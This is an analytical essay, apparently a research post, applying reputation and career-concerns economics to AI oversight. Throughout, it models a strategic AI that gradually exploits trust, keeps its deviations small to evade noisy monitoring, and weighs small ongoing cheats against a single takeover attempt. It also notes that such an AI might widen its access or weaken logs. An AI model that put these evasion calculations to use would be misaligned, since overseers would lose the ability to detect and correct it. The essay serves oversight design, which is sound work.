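Financial markets are a natural setting for this kind of exploitation because even honest forecasters are often wrong. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, study insiders and market "gurus" who can profit from misleading the public about what they know. They build on Sobel's model of friends and enemies, in which a false report can expose an enemy at once, but give the adviser imperfect information. A false report might then be an honest mistake, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding out.

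This is consistent with the impermanence theorem and with Mailath's description of the same model as one in which the adviser eventually reveals his type. The adviser's reputation approaches zero in the long run but never reaches it, because no single mistake proves dishonesty. An overseer in this position might become 99.9 percent sure that an AI was misaligned without any one incident that proved it.

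Anderson and Smith (2013), in *Dynamic Deception*, find a similar pattern without assuming that any type of agent is mechanically honest. In one of their examples, an army must choose between two places to invade. The army knows which place suits its forces better, and the defender sees only noisy signs of its preparations. Heavier preparation at the better place makes the invasion more effective but also helps the defender guess where it will come, so the army has to decide how quickly to use up its secret.

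How quickly the informed side exploits its secret depends on the ratio *rσ*²/*M*², where *r* is the rate at which it discounts the future, *σ*² is the variance of the noise and *M* is its maximum intensity of action. If the ratio is 1 or more, the informed side acts as it would in a game played only once, exploiting its secret as hard as it can whenever the other side leans towards the wrong answer. If the ratio is below 1, it holds back while the other side is fairly uncertain. With a discount rate of 10 percent a year and a maximum intensity of 1, it stops holding back once the variance reaches 10. An agent therefore exploits trust faster when oversight is noisier or when it is less patient.

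Anderson and Smith also calculate how long such a deception would yield gains. They assume that the informed side can act as intensely as it likes and faces no outside risk of exposure, and that its opponent starts out undecided. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the informed side collects 10 percent of the total value of its secret in the first year and 99 percent within about 15 years. The secret takes infinitely long on average to be fully revealed, but hardly any of its value is left to gain after those 15 years. They compare this with Bernard Madoff's fraud, which lasted about 15 years, although the match depends on the discount rate they chose.

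In their game, whatever one side gains the other loses, whereas most AI systems and their users can both benefit from honest work. The example still shows that gradual exploitation needs only a valuable secret, a noisy record and an agent that prefers its gains sooner rather than later. It doesn't depend on the somewhat artificial idea of a commitment type.

### Hiding suspicion from the agent

The proof of the impermanence theorem relies on the agent knowing when its reputation has settled, because cheating then does little damage to that reputation. An overseer might hope to prevent the decline by hiding its suspicions from the agent. For instance, a company could vary how closely it reviews an AI's work without telling the AI, and draw conclusions from results that only the company knows how to interpret.

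Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships*, show that this would not make the reputation last. They consider a single long-lived overseer whose past choices the agent cannot observe directly, so the agent doesn't know its own reputation. They also assume that the overseer's choices affect how often each public signal appears. From these signals, the agent gradually learns whatever parts of the overseer's private history still influence its behaviour, and it doesn't need to know the rest. An overseer that has become nearly convinced of the agent's honesty and acts on that belief will therefore eventually reveal it to the agent. The agent then finds that it can cheat with little consequence, as before.

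Secrecy might still delay the decline, because the theorem concerns only the long run and until then the agent can't be sure when cheating is safe.

Cripps and colleagues also prove that a single limit on how long a strategic agent's reputation is likely to last applies to all equilibria. For any small probability, such as 1 percent, there is a date after which the agent's reputation stays below 1 percent with a probability of more than 99 percent, whichever equilibrium is played. The original result alone would have allowed the reputation to last for a million periods in one equilibrium and a billion in another, with no upper limit, as long as it eventually disappeared in each.

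The same holds in games with a known end, provided they are long enough. Under noise, a strategic agent's reputation has almost certainly gone by a fixed number of periods after the start, so making the game longer only adds periods in which the overseer knows the agent is strategic. Under perfect monitoring, by contrast, good behaviour lasts until a fixed number of periods before the end.

### How long and how harmful

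These theorems prove that the fixed date exists but give no number for it, and it could be far beyond the working life of any AI system. The decline may also begin late. Mailath notes that the two types may behave identically for a long time before the strategic type starts to cheat, so even a strategic agent could have a clean record for several years without contradicting the theorem. If a developer retrains the agent, its type may change, and the theorem would then no longer apply.

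The harm can be large even when the agent loses its reputation gradually. In the example of constant cheating, the overseer gets 0 in each of about 100 periods instead of the 3 it would get from honest service, so it loses about 300 in total. Under perfect monitoring, it would have lost 3 before it withdrew its trust. The theorem describes the evidence that each breach leaves, and a very harmful breach can leave weak evidence if honest agents sometimes cause equally harmful accidents. The running game has only one size of breach, so it can't show which size an agent would prefer.

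For AI systems, the most questionable assumption is that no observation is ever conclusive. Suppose the overseer audits a random sample of the agent's work in depth, and each cheat has a 1 percent chance of producing proof that ends trust forever. The expected loss from a cheat is then a hundredth of *δ*/(1 − *δ*), the value of future trust. This exceeds the gain of 1 if *δ* is above about 0.99. The audit would not deter the agent with a discount factor of 0.9, but it could keep a very patient agent honest indefinitely. A bad outcome hardly matters to an agent with a reputation of 99.99 percent, but proof would destroy that reputation as completely as one of 60 percent.

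## When trust is rebuilt and betrayed again

Conclusive evidence of cheating permanently ruins an agent's reputation only if the agent's type is fixed. An overseer who thinks a dishonest agent may have since become honest has a reason to trust it again, and the agent can then betray the overseer again.

Phelan studied this possibility with the government that can tax or confiscate whatever households choose to produce. A trustworthy government always taxes, while an opportunistic (strategic) one does whichever benefits it more. Either type may turn into the other at the start of each period, and households know how likely this is but never see it happen. If types were fixed, a patient opportunistic government would never confiscate. Phelan proves that this no longer holds if types can change, however unlikely a change is.

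### Why permanent distrust fails

Mailath and Samuelson explain why the overseer in the running game cannot sustain a threat never to trust a cheater again. Suppose the overseer makes this threat and expects a strategic agent that it has caught to keep cheating. If the agent is then honest just once, the overseer has to conclude that the agent has become the commitment type, because a strategic agent would have cheated, and so it trusts the agent again in the next period. A strategic agent can foresee this, so it would be honest straight after a betrayal, contrary to what the overseer expected.

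After an opportunistic government confiscates, it randomises between confiscating again and imitating an honest government. If households expected it to imitate an honest one from then on, they would go on producing after every confiscation, so the government would lose nothing by confiscating and would do it again. It can't always confiscate either, because hardly anyone would produce and there would be little to seize, while one honest period would give it the best possible reputation. Phelan shows that there is only one equilibrium in which everyone's behaviour depends solely on the government's current reputation, and in it the government randomises for a fixed number of periods, *N*, after each betrayal.

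### Three periods of recovery

Suppose households produce only if the chance of honest taxation is at least 50 percent, and each type has a 5 percent chance per period of turning into the other. A confiscation proves that the government was opportunistic, so its reputation at the start of the next period is 5 percent, the chance that it has changed since. While the reputation is below 50 percent, an opportunist confiscates just often enough to keep the overall chance of honest taxation at one half, which leaves households indifferent. After each honest period,

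*new reputation = old reputation × (0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.05.*

The division by 0.5 comes from Bayes' rule, since honest taxation had a 50 percent chance of happening. The 0.9 and the 0.05 allow for unseen changes of type. The last column below also assumes a tax rate of 30 percent and a discount factor of 0.9.

| Honest periods since the last confiscation | Reputation | Chance an opportunist confiscates | Households that produce |
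|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 53% | 33% |
| 1 | 14% | 58% | 60% |
| 2 | 30% | 72% | 82% |
| 3 | 59% | 100% | 100% |

Here *N* is 3. After three honest periods every household produces, and an opportunist is then certain to confiscate. The temptation to confiscate grows with the number of households producing, so an opportunist needs a larger reward for each further period of restraint. The reward is that more households will produce next time, which is impossible once they all do.

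Few opportunists reach full trust. An opportunist has about a 6 percent chance of taxing honestly three times in a row, so most repeat betrayals happen while trust is still recovering.

If the government taxes honestly in the fourth period too, its reputation jumps to 95 percent. An opportunist would have confiscated, so the only remaining doubt is the 5 percent chance that the government has become opportunistic since. In this model, then, a betrayal after a long clean record always comes from a government that was sincere until just before, rather than one that had been waiting for its chance.

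When types change less often, recovery takes longer, but the betrayals continue. If each type has a 0.1 percent chance of changing, *N* rises from 3 to 8, and an opportunist still confiscates at least half the time while its reputation recovers. A patient opportunist that can never change never confiscates, so its behavior shifts oddly abruptly as the chance of change reaches zero.

The prediction also depends on which equilibrium the parties are in. Phelan describes another in which all households stop producing for a set time after a confiscation, then all resume, and the government stays honest to avoid another suspension. The suspension can't last beyond the point where the government's reputation passes 50 percent, because households would then produce anyway. In the example, it would last two periods and cost the government at most 0.6 of one period's output in lost taxes, less than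 the 0.7 it gains by confiscating. If the government's type changed less often, the suspension could be long enough to deter confiscation.

Trust doesn't always return gradually, because the pace depends on how much the agent can gain from cheating. In the running game, that gain is 1 at any level of trust. Mailath and Samuelson's version of the cycle has the same reputations, but the overseer trusts the agent with a probability of roughly 40 percent right after a betrayal and fully after one honest period. It trusts fully at a reputation of 14 percent because it expects even a strategic agent to behave honestly quite often.

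Phelan thinks the model roughly fits countries that break their promises about taxes or debt. They do so erratically, win back trust slowly, and are more likely to break a promise if they have recently broken one. The model does not reproduce the familiar fall in trust that sometimes precedes a betrayal, but Phelan conjectures that it would if households could see how badly the government needed money.

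### Reputations that never run out

The conclusion of the impermanence theorem also fails when an agent's type can change without the overseer seeing it. Mailath and Samuelson observe that a customer who has a bad meal at a favourite restaurant may conclude that something has changed, not that all the earlier good meals were flukes. An overseer who reasons this way can never be certain that an agent is strategic, so the agent always has some reputation to build on.

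*Impermanent types and permanent reputations* (Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, 2012) studies a setting in which a newcomer of unknown type may secretly replace the agent in any period. Suppose the chance of this is one in a thousand and half of all newcomers are honest. The agent's reputation, meaning the probability the overseer assigns to its being honest, can then never fall below 0.05 percent. Under perfect monitoring, each honest act roughly doubles the reputation if the overseer was withholding trust, so about ten such acts raise it from the minimum to 50 percent. A patient agent loses about 1 percent of its total payoff over ten periods without trust, even allowing for the chance that a newcomer replaces it first. As long as the agent keeps acting honestly, the possibility of further replacements can't bring its reputation back below 50 percent, because half of all newcomers are honest.

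A patient agent can therefore get a payoff close to 2 per period after any history, even one full of betrayals. Ekmekci and colleagues extend this result to noisy monitoring. Changes of type must be rare, but not so rare that the agent has to rebuild trust from almost nothing. Both conditions hold if the two sides interact very frequently.

The agent never loses its ability to win trust back, but its good conduct does not last. Under the impermanence theorem, overseers at least eventually learn what type of agent they have. If its type can change without their seeing it, they may never know conclusively.

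### When every agent is tempted

Phelan's trustworthy government cannot confiscate, so one confiscation proves that the government is not the trustworthy type. *Trust and betrayals* (Pei, 2021) has no such commitment type. Every type of agent gains by cheating, and the types differ only in how much they give up by being honest. That amount never changes for a given agent, and the overseer sees everything the agent does.

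In Pei's game, the agent gets 0 if the overseer withholds trust. If the overseer trusts it, the agent gets 1 for cheating and 1 − *θ* for honesty, where *θ* is its private cost. Suppose *θ* is either 0.2 or 0.6 and the overseer needs a 50 percent chance of honesty. If the overseer knew that the agent had the higher cost, the agent could earn at most 0.4 per period. When the cost is hidden, a patient high-cost agent can earn up to about

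(1 − 0.5 × 0.6) × (1 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.7 × 0.89 ≈ 0.62.

The 0.7 is what the high-cost agent would earn if it could commit to being honest exactly half the time. It can't earn quite that much, because it profits by resembling the low-cost type, which must also be willing to mix honesty with cheating. The low-cost type has no better type to imitate, so it can't earn more than the 0.8 it gets from constant honesty. As a result, overseers can trust the agent at most about 89 percent of the time.

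The agent's reputation is the probability the overseer assigns to its cost being low. Pei constructs an equilibrium in which the agent exploits trust gradually and the overseer can see it cheating. Both types mix honesty with cheating, and the low-cost type is honest more often. Cheating lowers the agent's reputation and honesty restores it, but no single act reveals the agent's type, because even the low-cost type sometimes cheats. When its reputation is nearly perfect, the high-cost agent always cheats, because it can rebuild the reputation it loses.

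This cycle ends when the overseer stops learning, either because the reputation has reached 100 percent or because the agent has cheated too often. From then on, the agent is honest whenever the overseer trusts it. Frequent cheating early on makes this final phase come sooner and benefit the agent less. In a longer version, *Trust and Betrayals* (2020), Pei also shows that for an example like this one, in the best equilibria for a patient agent, the high-cost type is honest at most about as often as it cheats.

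These are upper limits on what the agent can achieve, and in other equilibria the overseer never trusts it. Pei's assumption seems to fit an AI developer's position better than Phelan's does, because the developer can't be sure that even a well-trained model will never take a tempting shortcut. If the developer excuses a visible breach for that reason, a worse model can escape blame in the same way.

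### Overseers with the wrong model

So far the overseer has always known what honest behaviour looks like. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, considers an overseer who is slightly wrong about this. In the 90/80 example, suppose the overseer believes that an honest agent produces good outcomes 91 percent of the time, when the true rate is 90.

No behaviour by the agent can produce 91 percent. In equilibrium, the overseer correctly anticipates what a strategic agent would do, so even a perfect record of honesty by such an agent fits the strategic type slightly better than the imaginary honest one. The agent's reputation therefore falls by an average of at least 0.0006 in log odds per period, which would take it from 99 to 50 percent in about 7,800 periods. A sufficiently patient agent cares mostly about what happens after that. Vong proves that in every equilibrium such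 an agent earns no more than it could if the overseer knew its type. In this example, that limit is 1 per period, instead of almost 2 with a correct overseer.

The result holds however small the error is, if the agent is patient enough. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would give almost no weight to a decline that takes thousands of periods. The overseers don't gain from their high standards, because a strategic agent that can't keep a reputation has little reason to be honest.

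If the overseer errs in the other direction and believes that honest agents manage only 89 percent, a strategic agent can match this exactly by cheating one time in ten. Reputation then works as though the commitment type cheated that often, and a patient agent can earn about 2.1 per period. The reputation effect depends on whether the agent can produce the evidence that the overseer associates with honesty. Suppose 5 percent of reviews are inconclusive whatever the agent does, but the overseer thinks the figure would be 4 percent for an honest agent. The agent can't lower the figure, so its reputation effect collapses as it did with the 91 percent standard.

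Overseers can also be wrong about how a strategic agent behaves. Mailath and Samuelson describe a 2012 model by Jehiel and Samuelson in which the overseer sees every act but assumes that a strategic agent cheats at a constant rate. The overseer therefore considers only the number of honest and dishonest acts. The agent is honest until it has earned trust, then cheats whenever it can do so without losing that trust, and returns to honesty when it can't. The overseer never learns whether the agent is strategic. An AI could exploit an organisation in the same way if the organisation judged it by its overall pass rate and ignored when the failures occurred.

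### New versions of an AI model

Retraining can change an AI model's aims, so whether a new version is honest or strategic is arguably determined afresh. An overseer that extends its trust in one version to the next is in much the same position as Phelan's households. If each release had a 5 percent chance of turning an honest model into a strategic one, the new version's reputation for honesty could not exceed 95 percent, no matter how long the old version had been honest.

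The comparison fails in one important respect, because developers usually announce releases, whereas the changes of type Phelan describes can happen in any period without notice. An overseer can therefore restrict a new version's access until it has a record of its own. Between releases, if nobody alters the model, its type is fixed, and a patient strategic model again has reason to imitate an honest one. But the overseer can't see whether a release changed the model's aims. Similarly, when a developer catches a model cheating and retrains it, the retraining is public but its success is not, so the model's reputation restarts at the probability that the retraining worked.

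The election model in *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) is closer to announced releases, because voters see each change of officeholder and decide when to make one. Each newcomer is drawn at random and is either a good type who always works or an opportunist who may shirk, and voters see only noisy results. If work takes little effort, results are informative and politicians are patient, there is an equilibrium in which even opportunists always work. But there are also equilibria in which opportunists repeatedly take office and shirk. In these, voters sometimes dismiss an incumbent with a better reputation than a newcomer, because they expect an opportunist with that reputation to shirk more than a new one would.

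If conditions are too poor to keep opportunists working all the time, then in every equilibrium voters eventually dismiss each opportunist who takes office and end up keeping a good politician permanently. This result relies on each newcomer's type being independent of the last. That makes it less encouraging for people who can switch between AI models, because successive models from one developer share much of their training data and methods, so a betrayal by one version is also evidence against its replacement.

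## Why effort fades once the overseer has made up its mind

An agent with no hidden aims can still do worse work over the years. In 1980 the economist Eugene Fama argued that managers work hard without formal incentives because the labour market judges them by their results. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, turned this argument into the career-concerns model and found that the argument holds only under narrow conditions, and that in the simplest case the incentive to work fades to nothing.

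In each period, the agent's output is the sum of its ability, its effort and random noise. Employers in the market play the overseer's part and see only the total. Nobody, including the agent, knows the agent's ability, but everyone starts with the same estimate of it. Employers compete for the agent and pay in advance, so its pay equals the output they expect.

The agent dislikes effort. If everyone knew its ability, it would make no effort, because nothing it produced could change its future pay. Uncertainty about its ability gives it a reason to work, since a good result makes it look more able.

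### How much one result counts

The market subtracts the effort it expects from the output it sees, which leaves a noisy reading of ability. It then takes a weighted average of this reading and its previous estimate. The weights depend on precision, which is one divided by the variance. If the previous estimate has precision *h* and a single reading has precision *n*, the new reading gets a weight of

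*n* / (*h* + *n*),

and the precision of the estimate rises to *h* + *n*.

Suppose the initial estimate of ability and each result have a precision of 1. Just before result *t*, the estimate has precision *t*, so that result gets a weight of 1/(*t* + 1). If the initial estimate is 10 and the first result is 12, the estimate moves to 11. If the estimate were still 10 before the tenth result, a result of 12 would move it only to about 10.2.

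### What determines effort

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) solves a two-period version in which only one result can affect later pay. An extra unit of effort raises that result by 1 and raises later pay by the weight the market gives the result. The cost of effort *a* is *a*²/2, so one more unit costs about *a*. The agent therefore chooses effort equal to that weight, which is one half when the initial estimate and the noise are equally precise.

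In the endless version, each result goes on affecting pay, but later results dilute it. An extra unit of effort in period *t* raises pay by 1/(*t* + 1) in the next period, by 1/(*t* + 2) in the one after, and so on. With a discount factor of *δ*, the agent works until the cost of one more unit equals

*δ*/(*t* + 1) + *δ*²/(*t* + 2) + *δ*³/(*t* + 3) + …

(Holmstrom's published formula starts this sum one period too early. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, points out that today's effort can't affect pay the agent has already received.)

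With the same cost function, the sum also equals the amount of effort. The table uses a discount factor of 0.9, and its last column is for an agent whose ability changes over time.

| Period | Weight on this result, fixed ability | Effort, fixed ability | Effort, changing ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.56 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 33% | 1.23 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 25% | 1.04 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.76 |
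| 5 | 17% | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 14% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 13% | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 11% | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The efficient level of effort is 1, where the burden of one more unit equals the value of what it produces. An agent of fixed ability exceeds this level for the first three periods, then falls further and further below it. By period 100 its effort is about 0.08.

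Employers expect newcomers to work hard, so they don't overrate their ability. Newcomers have to work hard anyway, because employers would take a weaker result as a sign of low ability. Holmstrom compares the newcomers' position to a rat race. Later on, employers expect less effort and pay less.

This path depends on effort and ability adding together to produce a result. *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (2025) considers cases where effort also changes how much a result reveals about ability, which makes several outcomes possible. For example, if careless work reveals little about ability, an overseer that expects careless work will put little weight on the results, so the agent has little reason to take care.

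### Why changing ability keeps effort up

Holmstrom next lets ability rise or fall a little at random in every period. Old results then go out of date, and the market's estimate stops getting more precise once each new result adds only as much information as the latest change in ability removes. From then on, every new result gets the same weight, *w*. An extra unit of effort raises the next estimate by *w*, and each later result shrinks what is left of that gain by a factor of 1 − *w*. The discounted total is

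*δw* / (1 − *δ*(1 − *w*)).

In the last column of the table, the variance of the change in ability is a tenth of the variance of the noise. The weight then settles at about 27 percent and effort at about 0.71. If that variance were only a hundredth of the noise variance, effort would settle at 0.46. As the discount factor approaches 1, effort approaches the efficient level, however slowly ability changes.

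Change weakens the incentive to exert effort at first, since a result that will soon be out of date is worth less to the agent. After about six periods it strengthens the incentive, because the market still has something to learn. Effort therefore continues, much as the possibility of unseen change kept betrayals going in Phelan's model of governments.

### Slackening is not exploitation

Unlike a strategic agent, Holmstrom's agent knows nothing about itself that the overseer doesn't, and everyone knows it would rather work less. Because the market already expects the agent to slacken, the lower output doesn't, on average, reduce the market's estimate of the agent's ability.

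The possible harm differs too. An agent that stops trying altogether still produces whatever its ability alone yields, but one with hostile aims could make things worse than if it had done nothing.

Slackening and gradual exploitation both happen because the next outcome will hardly change what the overseer believes once that belief has settled. This is why Holmstrom's agent slackens and why a strategic agent with a settled reputation cheats. Cheating erodes the overseer's belief even if the overseer anticipates it, but slackening can continue indefinitely because the market's belief about the agent's ability is correct.

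The distinction is less clear for an AI. An AI that worked hard only while its results affected how people assessed it would count as a strategic type, even if it only wanted to save effort. Its developers would at least have learned that its good record was conditional.

### Do career incentives fade in practice?

Teachers are a useful test case because their salaries barely depend on their results. In *Career Concerns Incentives and Teacher Effort*, Hansen (2008) studied public school teachers in North Carolina over 13 school years. Hansen assumed that schools reward a good reputation in other ways, such as better teaching assignments, and used sick and personal leave as a rough measure of low effort, since teachers can take both at short notice. The median teacher was absent for seven days a year. Hansen compared each teacher's absences across years and found about one more day in the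 second year at a school than in the first, with no further rise after that. This looks more like the changing-ability column of the table, where most of the fall in effort comes early, than like a long decline towards zero.

Teachers also accumulate unused sick leave, so absences might rise with years of service for reasons unrelated to reputation. A new principal's arrival is a better test, because the principal has to judge the staff afresh while teachers' leave balances stay the same. Absences were lower under a new principal and rose again the longer the principal stayed, though the effect was smaller than when teachers changed schools.

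Hansen also found that teachers were absent about one extra day in their last year before moving to another school, and about five extra days in their last year before leaving the state's public schools. Absences were roughly 50 percent higher in the second half of the final year than in the first. Hansen reads this as shirking by teachers who had learned they were leaving. Their students' test results suffered. An illness that began during the year could produce the same pattern, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from new principals.

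Kuo (2024), a dissertation on the same state, found instead that teachers had about the same effect on their students' test scores after receiving tenure (permanent job protection) as before. Test scores may be too coarse to reflect an extra day or two of absence, and Hansen also couldn't use them to separate early effort from early learning. Still, Kuo's result is evidence against any large drop in effort once a teacher's job is safe.

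Effort can also recover when someone starts paying attention again. Gershenson (2016), in *Performance Standards and Employee Effort*, found that teacher absences at North Carolina schools fell by about 10 percent in the year after the schools missed their targets under a federal law that threatened sanctions for repeated failure.

The evidence from business is mixed. If career incentives weaken towards retirement, firms should tie older executives' pay more closely to results. Gibbons and Murphy (1991), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns*, found support for this in the relation between chief executives' pay and stock-market performance. However, Camargo, Lange and Pastorino estimate that career concerns matter much less for performance pay than the skills people acquire on the job and their need for insurance against uncertainty about their own ability.

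Career concerns don't always improve conduct while they last. In another of Holmstrom's examples, a risk-averse manager hides good investment opportunities because a failed project would make the manager look untalented. Chevalier and Ellison, in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, found similar caution among younger managers in data from 1992 to 1994. They were more likely than older managers to lose their jobs over poor results, and they held more conventional portfolios. An AI that cared about its assessment might likewise prefer tasks where it could blame any failure on outside causes.

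Researchers can control what each side knows in a laboratory, which they can't do with records of real careers. In *Career concerns incentives*, Koch, Morgenstern and Raab (2009) had 84 students play managers and firms for 12 rounds. In each round, managers were randomly assigned an ability between 0 and 19, which they couldn't see, and chose a costly effort on the same scale. Firms then bid for the manager, whose value to them depended only on ability. When firms saw only the sum of ability and effort, average effort was 6.96, and managers chose zero effort in 17 percent of cases. When firms saw ability separately, average effort fell to 4.17, and managers chose zero effort in 40 percent of cases. The theory predicts zero effort in every case when ability is visible, and Koch and colleagues attribute much of the gap between this prediction and the results to mistakes.

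An earlier experiment by Irlenbusch and Sliwka found the opposite, with an average effort of 3.56 when ability was hidden and 5.50 when it was visible. Firms in that experiment profited from effort and could make generous offers before managers chose how hard to work, so managers could repay generosity with effort. Koch and colleagues think this exchange of favours overwhelmed the career incentive. Their own experiment isolates the mechanism better, but it drew new abilities every round and so couldn't show effort fading as a record grows.

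### Reading a decline in an AI's work

Suppose an AI system has done good work for two years and its error rate then starts to climb. The most mundane explanation is that its tasks have become harder, since people tend to give harder work to an agent that has done well. If it succeeds at 95 percent of routine tasks and 80 percent of hard ones, and the share of hard tasks rises from 10 to 50 percent, its overall success rate falls from 93.5 to 87.5 percent without any change in the agent. The overseer can check this by comparing the AI's past and present success rates on tasks of similar difficulty, or by giving it some of its old tasks again. If it does those as well as before, harder work is the likely cause, unless it recognised the old tasks as a test. If it does worse, the overseer should first find out whether anyone has altered the model, its instructions or its tools.

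It's unclear how far the career-concerns explanation applies to AI. A deployed model earns no salary, and its effort would respond to its reputation only if it considered how people were assessing it. Training might also have taught it to save effort wherever nobody looks closely, so its work would get worse as overseers checked it less. A fresh and visible evaluation should then improve its work, much as a new principal reduced absences. But a strategic agent would also behave better if it thought its reputation was at stake. An improvement would therefore be evidence that harder tasks hadn't caused the decline, but it would do little to show whether the AI had been slackening or exploiting trust.

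The content of an agent's errors is better evidence than their number of whether it is saving effort or exploiting trust. We should expect an agent that is saving effort to skip checks and do shallow work wherever care takes a lot of effort, whether or not the resulting errors help it, while one that is exploiting trust should make errors that serve its aims, such as requesting permissions it doesn't need or weakening a log. An error that took extra work to make is especially hard to explain as an attempt to save effort. This test can fail, because a careful strategic agent could exploit trust in ways that also save effort, such as leaving out a security check.

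Suppose the overseer puts the probability that the AI is exploiting its trust at 1 percent, and thinks a slow decline would occur in 30 percent of such cases and 20 percent of all others. Seeing the decline raises the probability only to 1.5 percent. If the overseer instead found errors that took effort to make and widened the AI's access, and thought them 50 times as likely if the AI was exploiting its trust, the probability would rise to about 34 percent.

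## One large deviation or many small ones

An agent in the running game can only cheat or not cheat. In practice, it could often choose how much to take, for example slightly more access than a task needs or much more. The best size for the agent depends on how much it gains from a deviation of size *x* and how likely the overseer is to detect that deviation.

### Why small deviations take so long to detect

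Suppose an honest AI fails at 2 percent of its tasks, and a strategic one adds deliberate failures that look like ordinary ones. The overseer counts failures until the record favours the higher rate by 100 to 1, which lowers a reputation of 99 percent to about 50 percent. The number of tasks needed is roughly ln 100, or 4.6, divided by the average evidence per task, which the drift formula for reputations gives.

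| Failure rate | Tasks needed | Extra failures by then |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 38 | 4 |
| 4% | 580 | 12 |
| 3% | 2,100 | 21 |
| 2.5% | 7,800 | 39 |
| 2.1% | 183,000 | 183 |

An agent that raises its failure rate by a tenth of a percentage point does a tenth as much damage per task as one that raises it by a full point. But it lasts almost 90 times as long, so it does about nine times as much damage in total.

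A smaller deviation produces fewer extra failures, and each failure is weaker evidence. Against a baseline failure rate of 2 percent, one failure multiplies the odds against the agent by 1.5 if the strategic type fails 3 percent of the time, but by only 1.05 if it fails 2.1 percent of the time. For a small deviation of size *x*, the evidence per task is proportional to *x*², so the detection time is proportional to 1/*x*². Halving the deviation makes detection take about four times as long and roughly doubles the total damage.

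Even a small rate of extra failures stands out from chance variation over enough tasks, because the extra failures grow in proportion to the number of tasks, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. Over 2,100 tasks, an honest agent would fail about 42 times, give or take 6, so 21 extra failures (1% of tasks) stand out. Over 183,000 tasks, it would fail about 3,700 times, give or take 60, so about 180 extra failures (about 0.1% of tasks) stand out to the same degree.

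A better statistical test would not reduce the number of tasks much. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves a lower limit on the average number of tasks needed by any test that is certain to catch the deviation eventually and has at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm. If results are independent and the failure rate is constant, such a test needs on average at least as many tasks as the table shows. If the overseer doesn't know how small a deviation to look for, the number needed grows slightly faster than the inverse square of the deviation's size as the deviation shrinks.

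The overseer also has to know how often honest agents fail. The limit that Agrawal and colleagues prove depends on the possible honest failure rate closest to the agent's actual rate. If honest agents might fail as often as 2.05 percent of the time, establishing that 2.1 percent is too high takes about 750,000 tasks instead of 183,000. If they might fail 2.1 percent of the time, no number of tasks is enough.

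### The best size for a steady gain

Suppose the agent gains *x* in every period until the overseer detects it, and the chance of detection per period is *x*²/*c*. The constant *c* is larger when the record is noisier. Let *r* be the agent's discount rate, so that *r* = 0.01 corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.99. The agent's expected total gain is then approximately

*x* / (*r* + *x*²/*c*).

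The total is largest at *x* = √(*rc*), where it equals ½√(*c*/*r*). At that size, the chance of detection per period equals the discount rate. An agent that makes smaller deviations gives up current gains to protect future gains that it discounts, while one that makes larger deviations loses more to detection than it gains.

In the table, *c* = 100, *r* = 0.01, and the agent keeps what it takes in the period when the overseer catches it.

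| Size of deviation | Chance of detection per period | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 40 |
| 1 | 1% | 50 |
| 2 | 4% | 40 |
| 5 | 25% | 19 |
| 10 | 100% | 10 |
| 100 | 100% | 100 |

If the agent were a hundred times more patient, its best deviation size would fall from 1 to 0.1 and its total gain would rise from 50 to 500.

The constant chance of detection is a simplification, because evidence accumulates and makes later deviations riskier than the first few. If detection instead came after exactly *c*/*x*² periods, the best size would be about 11 percent smaller and the total about 28 percent larger, but both would still depend on *c* and *r* in the same way.

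### When a single attempt is worth more

The last two rows of the table show why intermediate sizes are unattractive. Once detection is certain, the agent is in the same position as under perfect monitoring and should take as much as it can. In this example, it needs to take more than 50 at once to do better than by taking 1 at a time.

Large attempts can also fail. If an attempt is worth *V* and succeeds with probability *p*, and failure leaves the agent with nothing, it beats gradual exploitation when *pV* is greater than ½√(*c*/*r*). An attempt worth 1,000 would need a success probability above 5 percent. (When to make the attempt is a separate question, which depends on the agent's patience and its risk of replacement.)

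Greater patience can favour either pattern. If the prize is a fixed 1,000, the hundredfold increase in patience raises the required probability of success from 5 to 50 percent, because gradual exploitation becomes more valuable. If success instead brings a permanent income of 10 per period, the prize is worth 10/*r*, which is 1,000 at the original discount rate and 100,000 at the lower one. The required probability then falls from 5 to 0.5 percent. This second case is more worrying because a successful takeover presumably looks more like a permanent income than a fixed sum.

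An agent waiting to make a large attempt should also be more careful in the meantime. Let *W* be the value it would lose if the overseer detected it. Each period it gains *x* and loses *W* with probability *x*²/*c*, so the best deviation size is *c*/(2*W*). If the agent expects only further small gains, *W* is 50 and the best size is 1, as before. If the prospect of a large attempt raises *W* to 500, the best size falls to 0.1. Such an agent might avoid small deviations almost entirely.

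### Thresholds and diminishing returns

So far, doubling the size of a deviation has doubled the agent's gain. Suppose instead that the gain is proportional to *x*^*a*. A very patient agent cares about the gain per unit of detection risk, which is proportional to *x*^(*a* − 2), so smaller deviations are better for it unless *a* is at least 2. Increasing returns to scale only require *a* to be above 1, and a large deviation is favoured only if doubling the size more than quadruples the gain.

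With the numbers in the table, a power of 1.5 raises the best size only from 1 to about 1.7. Diminishing returns lower the best size, to about 0.6 for a power of 0.5.

A threshold is the extreme form of increasing returns. If taking less than 10 at a time is worthless to the agent, its best steady policy is to take exactly 10, but the overseer catches that immediately, so in practice the agent would make one attempt or none.

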